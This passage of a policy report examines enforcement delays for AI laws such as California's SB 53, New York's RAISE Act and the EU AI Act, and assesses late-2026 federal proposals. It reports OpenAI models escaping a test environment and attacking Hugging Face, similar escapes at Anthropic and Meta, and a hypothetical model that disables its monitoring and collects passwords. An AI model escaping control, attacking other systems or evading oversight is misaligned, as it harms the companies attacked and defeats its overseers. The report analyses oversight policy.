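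The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Ten months later, it had apparently neither sued OpenAI nor publicly cleared the company.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident

The most serious known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, fell outside SB 53. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through a message board they had found, and 700 of them joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

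SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. To count as catastrophic, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
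4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that the attack met every part of that definition. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the test was "designed to elicit this behavior".

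New York and Illinois copied these four categories almost word for word, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. A deadline would also have helped little at first because OpenAI didn't yet know what its models had done. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, which didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office could demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic without showing that anyone had been hurt.

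In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), amount to a list of what SB 53 lacks, including wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

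California has begun to prepare for independent testing. In September, Newsom signed two laws that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). But SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire either.

### What the public can see, and what the silence means

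Anyone can read a developer's framework and the report it publishes with each new model, though the company can redact trade secrets and security details. The public can't use California's public records law to get incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use of models, or whistleblowers' reports, because SB 53 exempts all three.

The first official information on incidents is due in January 2027, when the emergency office must begin sending the Legislature an annual report with anonymised totals. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported any incidents. The attorney general must also produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

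The lack of announced cases has at least three possible explanations. Companies may be complying, which is quite plausible because they write their own frameworks. The state may be missing violations, since SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to inspect a company or demand documents beyond those the law requires. Or the attorney general may be investigating in private, as prosecutors often do before they sue.

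Weak detection can't explain the GPT-5.3-Codex case, because the press had reported the allegation. The ambiguous framework probably made a lawsuit unattractive, or an investigation is still going on. For incidents, the high threshold is a sufficient explanation, and even a total of zero in January would not show that 2026 was a safe year.

If the attorney general has sent no confidential demands, SB 53's enforcement lag had exceeded 430 days by early December. Only about 340 of those days came after the law's duties took effect, less time than the Irish data protection regulator took to issue its first fine.

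The underlying disagreement is about whether disclosure is enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's gap analysis objects that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but does not verify that they act on them. *Trust but Verify* takes a middle position, treating the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules while also calling for better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. The Hugging Face case is a particular problem for that view, because the law failed to collect the most important evidence of its first year.

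### If a developer hides an incident

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in annual revenue. On 1 March 2027, an engineer finds that a model doing routine coding work has secretly switched off its monitoring and collected passwords for other companies' networks. If this clearly counts as the fourth kind of incident, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March, but its managers decide to say nothing.

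At this point only the company knows about the incident. It must still send each state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Leaving the incident out of a summary may also break the rule against misleading statements, but an official reading the summary would have nothing to compare it with.

The states would most likely find out from the engineer. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against an employee whose job includes managing such risks, but New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own. A victim or a journalist could also alert the states. The Illinois auditor would start in 2028 at the earliest, and might never look for unreported incidents.

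Once they knew, the three attorneys general could sue. They would have to prove that the incident met the definition and show when the developer learned of it. New York's office could ask questions and pass on what it learned, but it could not fine the developer for the missing report. The victims couldn't sue under the New York or Illinois Act.

If all three states won and each court imposed the maximum for a first violation, the company would pay $3 million, or 0.03% of its annual revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million. None of the three state laws sets a daily penalty for a late incident report, so the fine doesn't grow with the delay.

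If the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $300,000, far less than it might lose by delaying a product. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws would probably worry it more. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, a $3 million fine would be only 0.6% of revenue.

### Could Washington override these laws?

Congress can override state laws, and the text of SB 53 allows for this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding the three states' frontier-AI laws, although some draft bills would override parts of state AI laws.

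Lawsuits are a more immediate threat. Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the order in xAI's lawsuit was still blocking enforcement in Colorado in June, even though the state had replaced its AI law. A similar case against New York or Illinois could stop enforcement before the state had handled any incident reports. OpenAI is less likely to sue because it supports a tougher law in California, but another company could. Apparently, no court had blocked any of the three laws by early December.

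Federal agencies could also weaken SB 53 without a lawsuit. It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and some of the largest developers sell to federal agencies. The emergency office may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of California's, even if that standard doesn't require them to notify California. New York closed this gap by requiring developers to send its office a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

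## How far should this record lower confidence in future frontier-AI rules?

The record is a good reason to expect future frontier-AI rules to take effect late, but a weaker reason to expect them to fail. Most of the laws described so far eventually applied to companies, and Ofcom and the AI Office sent their first formal questions within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so. Much of the delay came from how legislators wrote the laws, so a careful reader can spot some of the risk of delay in a bill before a vote.

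The pessimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators enforced past AI and online-safety rules late, or hardly at all.
2. Rules for frontier AI have to go through the same steps.
3. Regulators will therefore enforce frontier rules late, or hardly at all.

### Was enforcement really that slow?

The first request for information came just under a year after the EU published the Digital Services Act, at most 531 days after the Online Safety Act and 773 days after the AI Act. The first large fine under the GDPR came about two years and eight months after publication. The first fine under the Online Safety Act came almost two years after enactment, and the first under the Digital Services Act took a little over three. When a European legislature adopts a new digital law, a reasonable guess is therefore one to two years until the first request for information and two to three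 until the first fine. Four laws are a small sample, but they are the closest comparisons available.

Waits that legislators built into the laws account for more than 95% of the lag for both Ofcom and the AI Office, so the record is better evidence about how legislators write laws than about how regulators behave. A future legislature could choose a shorter wait, but it may have the same reasons for choosing a long one.

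Late enforcement is also much more typical of new laws than of old ones. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT blocked ten days after a data leak, under a law that had applied for almost five years. A frontier rule that extends an existing power should therefore have a better chance of timely enforcement than one that creates a new system.

There is stronger evidence that rules are hardly enforced even after they take effect. New York City barely enforced its hiring law, companies have paid about 0.5% of Ireland's data protection fines, and most of Ofcom's early fines went unpaid. An earlier start date would not have prevented these failures, because the duties were already in force.

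These laws are also a biased sample, because people study and report on laws that cause trouble more than laws that companies simply obey. The average law probably fares somewhat better than these cases suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

### Do frontier rules need the same steps?

Frontier-AI duties have started sooner than some other technology duties. California's began three months after the governor signed SB 53, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began just under thirteen months after publication. The Online Safety Act's first large set took almost seventeen months, and the AI Act's main high-risk duties will take 41 if the new dates hold. California skipped one of the slowest steps, waiting for a regulator's code or a European standard, by telling developers to write their own safety frameworks. But this approach can leave the rules vague, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex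 showed.

Other features of frontier AI should help enforcement. There are few companies to supervise, so the AI Office has far more staff for each one than Ofcom does. Central supervision also avoids relying on national authorities, which 18 EU countries had not finished naming by June 2026.

Public attention is high too. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites. Attention can get a minister to sign an order within days, as it did with section 138, but it does less to speed up the enforcement that follows. The Grok images were front-page news in January, but Ofcom's case against X was still open in December.

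However, the expertise needed to enforce frontier-AI rules is scarcer. A council inspector can learn in an afternoon to check a website for age controls, but few people can tell whether a developer has tested a model properly, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

The evidence is also harder to get. A victim of intimate-image abuse can take a screenshot, but nobody outside a laboratory can see what a model did during an internal test. In September 2026 a group of at least 18 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do, or into whether companies keep their own commitments (ARI (2026)). These groups want stricter rules, so they have a motive to stress the problem, but they are right that the evidence is inside the companies.

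Lobbying is stronger as well. Industry pressure helped weaken SB 53 before it passed. Some companies now ask for regulation, and OpenAI wants California's law to be tougher, but a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new proposals Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November were coolly received outside the company.

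Models also change while the enforcer is getting ready. Between the AI Act's publication in July 2024 and the AI Office's first requests in August 2026, OpenAI alone released at least seven leading models (o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), or one about every 110 days. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the biggest AI developers. The AI Office's lag was about half as long as those four years.

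How much a delay in enforcement matters depends on the rule. An order to fix one model's safeguards may arrive after the company has replaced the model. A duty to admit inspectors, keep records or report incidents applies to each new model, so delay weakens it less.

The advantages mostly affect early steps, such as bringing the duties into force, choosing an enforcer and sending the first letter, while the difficulties mostly affect the later steps of noticing a breach, proving it and imposing a penalty that survives challenge. Frontier rules will probably take effect and lead to formal questions sooner than the Online Safety Act did, but there is no good reason to expect faster penalties.

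### Seventy agreements

In *Implementation* (1973), Pressman and Wildavsky gave the classic argument for pessimism about long sequences of steps. They studied a federal programme that in 1966 promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California. Officials hoped it would create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed black residents. Hardly anyone opposed the programme, but three years later it had created very few jobs.

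They counted 70 agreements that the programme needed from federal agencies, the city, the port and others. If each agreement is 99% likely and they are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is about 49% (0.99^70). If each is 95% likely, the chance is only about 3%. A programme can therefore fail even when each agreement is very likely.

The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that officials do not behave like this. They try again after a refusal. They negotiate several agreements as one package. And agreements influence each other, because people are more willing to join a project that already has support. Each of these changes the result a great deal:

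| Assumption | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 70 agreements, each 99% likely, one attempt | 49% |
| 70 agreements, each 95% likely, one attempt | 3% |
| The same, with one retry after each refusal | 84% |
| The same 70 in ten packages, each package 95% likely, one attempt | 60% |

In the retry case, an agreement fails only if both attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so each agreement succeeds 99.75% of the time.

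Bowen's points fit the record of AI laws better than the original calculation does. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines and then delivered their first standard. Ireland's regulator imposed large fines after years of very little enforcement. Delays are more common than outright failures, such as the British age checks that ministers abandoned in 2019.

But retries take time. With 70 agreements that each fail 5% of the time, officials can expect three or four refusals. If each refusal delays the programme by three months and nothing else can proceed in the meantime, the programme finishes about ten months late. That is a nuisance when building a road or a harbour, but a frontier-AI developer could release two or three new models in that time, so persistence helps less here than it did in Oakland.

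The steps can also fail together for the same reason. A government that loses interest in a law may delay its start, underfund its enforcer and discourage investigations. Retrying a failed step does not help if the same minister makes the same decision each time.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for any AI law, so the arithmetic is not a forecast, but it does show that removing steps helps. If each step has a 95% chance of succeeding on one attempt, a law with ten steps gets through all of them 60% of the time, compared with 77% for a law with five.

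### When does breaking a rule pay?

Late enforcement would matter less if companies obeyed the rules anyway. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard way of thinking about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule if

gain from the breach > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, a new model's weights at least 21 days before releasing it. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

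Suppose a new model would earn its developer $2 million in profit a day. Skipping the 21-day wait would then be worth $42 million. If the government needs 200 days to establish the breach, the minimum fine comes to $20 million. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected fine is $10 million, well below the $42 million gain. For the fine alone to deter this company, it would have to exceed $84 million, or $420,000 a day. The bill sets only a minimum, so the actual fine could be that high, but the company would be betting on a lower one.

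A daily fine still has an advantage over a fixed one, such as SB 53's, because the company owes twice as much if the government takes twice as long to act.

The usual reply is that companies also obey rules to protect their reputation, keep customers and avoid liability in court. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although no known legal duty required it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer.

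The formula can include these pressures. If exposure would also cost the developer $150 million in lost business, the expected loss rises from $10 million to $85 million, and the breach is no longer profitable. But the developer faces the penalty and the lost business only if somebody discovers the breach, so reputation does not make up for weak detection. Competition can also push developers to abandon safety commitments, as when Anthropic blamed competition for its decision to drop its promise to pause.

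The chance of detection therefore matters most in the formula, because doubling it doubles every kind of loss, while doubling the fine increases only one.

### Five checks for a new rule

The cases suggest five things to look for in any new rule:

1. **A start date in the law itself.** Section 138 waited 232 days because a minister had to choose one.
2. **Duties that work without unwritten documents.** The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards and guidelines were not ready.
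3. **An enforcer that already exists and has money for the job.** New York City's consumer department existed but got no new resources for the hiring law.
4. **Power to inspect without waiting for a complaint.** Hardly any job seekers complained in New York, because they had no way of knowing that a tool had rejected them.
5. **A penalty that matters to the company.** The maximum first fine under SB 53 is small change for a large developer, and a large fine means little if nobody can collect it.

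The checks give sensible results for existing laws, which is unsurprising because they come from these same cases. SB 53 does well on the first two and badly on the last two, and it has produced no announced case. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do fairly well on all five, though the AI Office is short of specialists. The office was demanding documents within weeks. New York's RAISE Act, which has a funded office but small fines, will be a fairer test of the checks from January 2027.

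A rule can also pass all five checks and still disappoint. The checks don't test whether the law covers the right events. California's law, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because nobody died. A reader also can't tell from a statute whether the people in charge will want to use it.

### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei calls it "an early outline", so Congress would still have to decide when the law takes effect, who enforces it and what the fines are.

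The embedded evaluators are the most promising part. They would have access much like an employee's, so they could notice a problem without a whistleblower or a complaint. None of the state laws has a provision as strong. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Their value under a law would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they had to report their findings to the government.

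The speed limit is harder to enforce. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Somebody would have to write a technical standard defining "much stronger", and the EU took years to produce standards of that kind. Outsiders also couldn't see a breach, because the company would be using its own model on its own computers. Without the evaluators, this rule would depend almost entirely on the company's word.

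Anthropic circulated an earlier draft bill in Congress in October. It would cover only risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*). The department already exists and has shown it can act within days. But the bill's threshold resembles the one in California's law, and a serious warning sign could again fall below it.

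In the autumn, Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim tried to force a vote on a different bill. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and make developers share new models with the federal government before releasing them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). Warner's July bill has the same two main features and adds a public registry, incident databases and a place for the NSA to test models.

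The duty to hand over a model is unusually easy to check, because a release is public and the government knows whether it received the model. The NSA already has technical staff, though the board would be new and would need members, money and procedures.

The July bill's weak point is its definition of a frontier model. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines one as a model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This definition will not go out of date as quickly as a computing threshold. But each developer would have to judge whether its own model is dangerous enough to count, and New York's employers showed how often companies make such judgements in their own favour. The bill would probably also miss a model that escapes during an internal test, because it applies when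 a model enters commerce.

The enforcement record matters for future frontier-AI rules only if a bill passes. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation when technology executives visited the White House on 29 September. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could push a bill through even if the White House is unenthusiastic. The President could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

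If Congress enacted a law on 1 July 2027 and the law took as long as the Online Safety Act or the AI Act to produce a formal request, that request would come between December 2028 and August 2029. A law that relied on the NSA and started within months could produce one much sooner.

Britain is further from having a rule. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Uuk reports that the EU is also pursuing global rules through the G20, the G7 and the United Nations.

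As described so far, the Compact would not pass any of the five checks, and it would be unfair to expect it to. International principles can influence what companies and governments promise, as the Seoul summit did. But each country would have to turn the principles into national law before they could bind companies, so the Compact adds a step to the start of the sequence without removing any others.

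Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A bill would have one advantage, which is that the AI Security Institute already employs the specialists that the EU's AI Office has struggled to find. But if Parliament passed it in mid-2028 and again tied the duties to codes of practice, and if the wait was as long as the Online Safety Act's, the duties would not take effect until November 2029. The sections on commencement and codes are the ones to read first in any such bill.

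### What faster enforcement would cost

The simplest remedy is a default start date, as in Australia, which would add only one sentence to a British bill. But some duties would then start before anyone had explained them, and careful companies would spend money on guesses that turned out wrong. Legislators can limit this by delaying the fines, as the EU did for general-purpose models, while letting the regulator demand documents from the first day.

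They could also let a regulator's draft code apply until the final one is ready. Ofcom had drafts of its illegal-content codes two weeks after Royal Assent, so platforms could have had provisional instructions more than a year earlier. But those drafts had not been through consultation or Parliament. Some measures would have been mistaken, and companies would have had good grounds to challenge any penalty based on the drafts.

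Hiring before a law passes would deal with the shortage of expertise. Rai (2026), in *World's Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten*, favours this order and points to India, whose guidelines call for an AI Safety Institute before any binding AI law. Rai thinks the EU's timetable slipped partly because the EU adopted the AI Act before building the institutions.

Fifty specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $25 million over two years, less than the developer in the earlier example would gain by skipping a three-week wait. If the law never passed, they could still test models, as the British institute does. A greater risk than wasted money is that a government treats the new institute as a substitute for the law. Sceptics may see India's approach as mere delay, which Rai calls "a fair concern". Legislators could reduce the risk by setting a date for introducing the bill when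 they fund the institute, though a later government could ignore the date.

Placing inspectors inside companies would raise the chance of detecting violations more than any other available option. But the inspectors would see valuable secrets, and working beside developers every day may lead them to share the developers' view of what is safe. Rotating inspectors between companies would help them stay independent, but each inspector would then learn several competitors' secrets.

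Fines would deter more if companies had to pay them, or provide a bank guarantee, before appealing. The European Commission already asks for one or the other in competition cases. If Ireland had done the same, its regulator would not have been waiting for billions of euros in fines. A company that won its appeal would have had its money tied up for years, so the government should pay it interest. Small companies might be unable to raise the money, but the frontier developers these laws cover are large.
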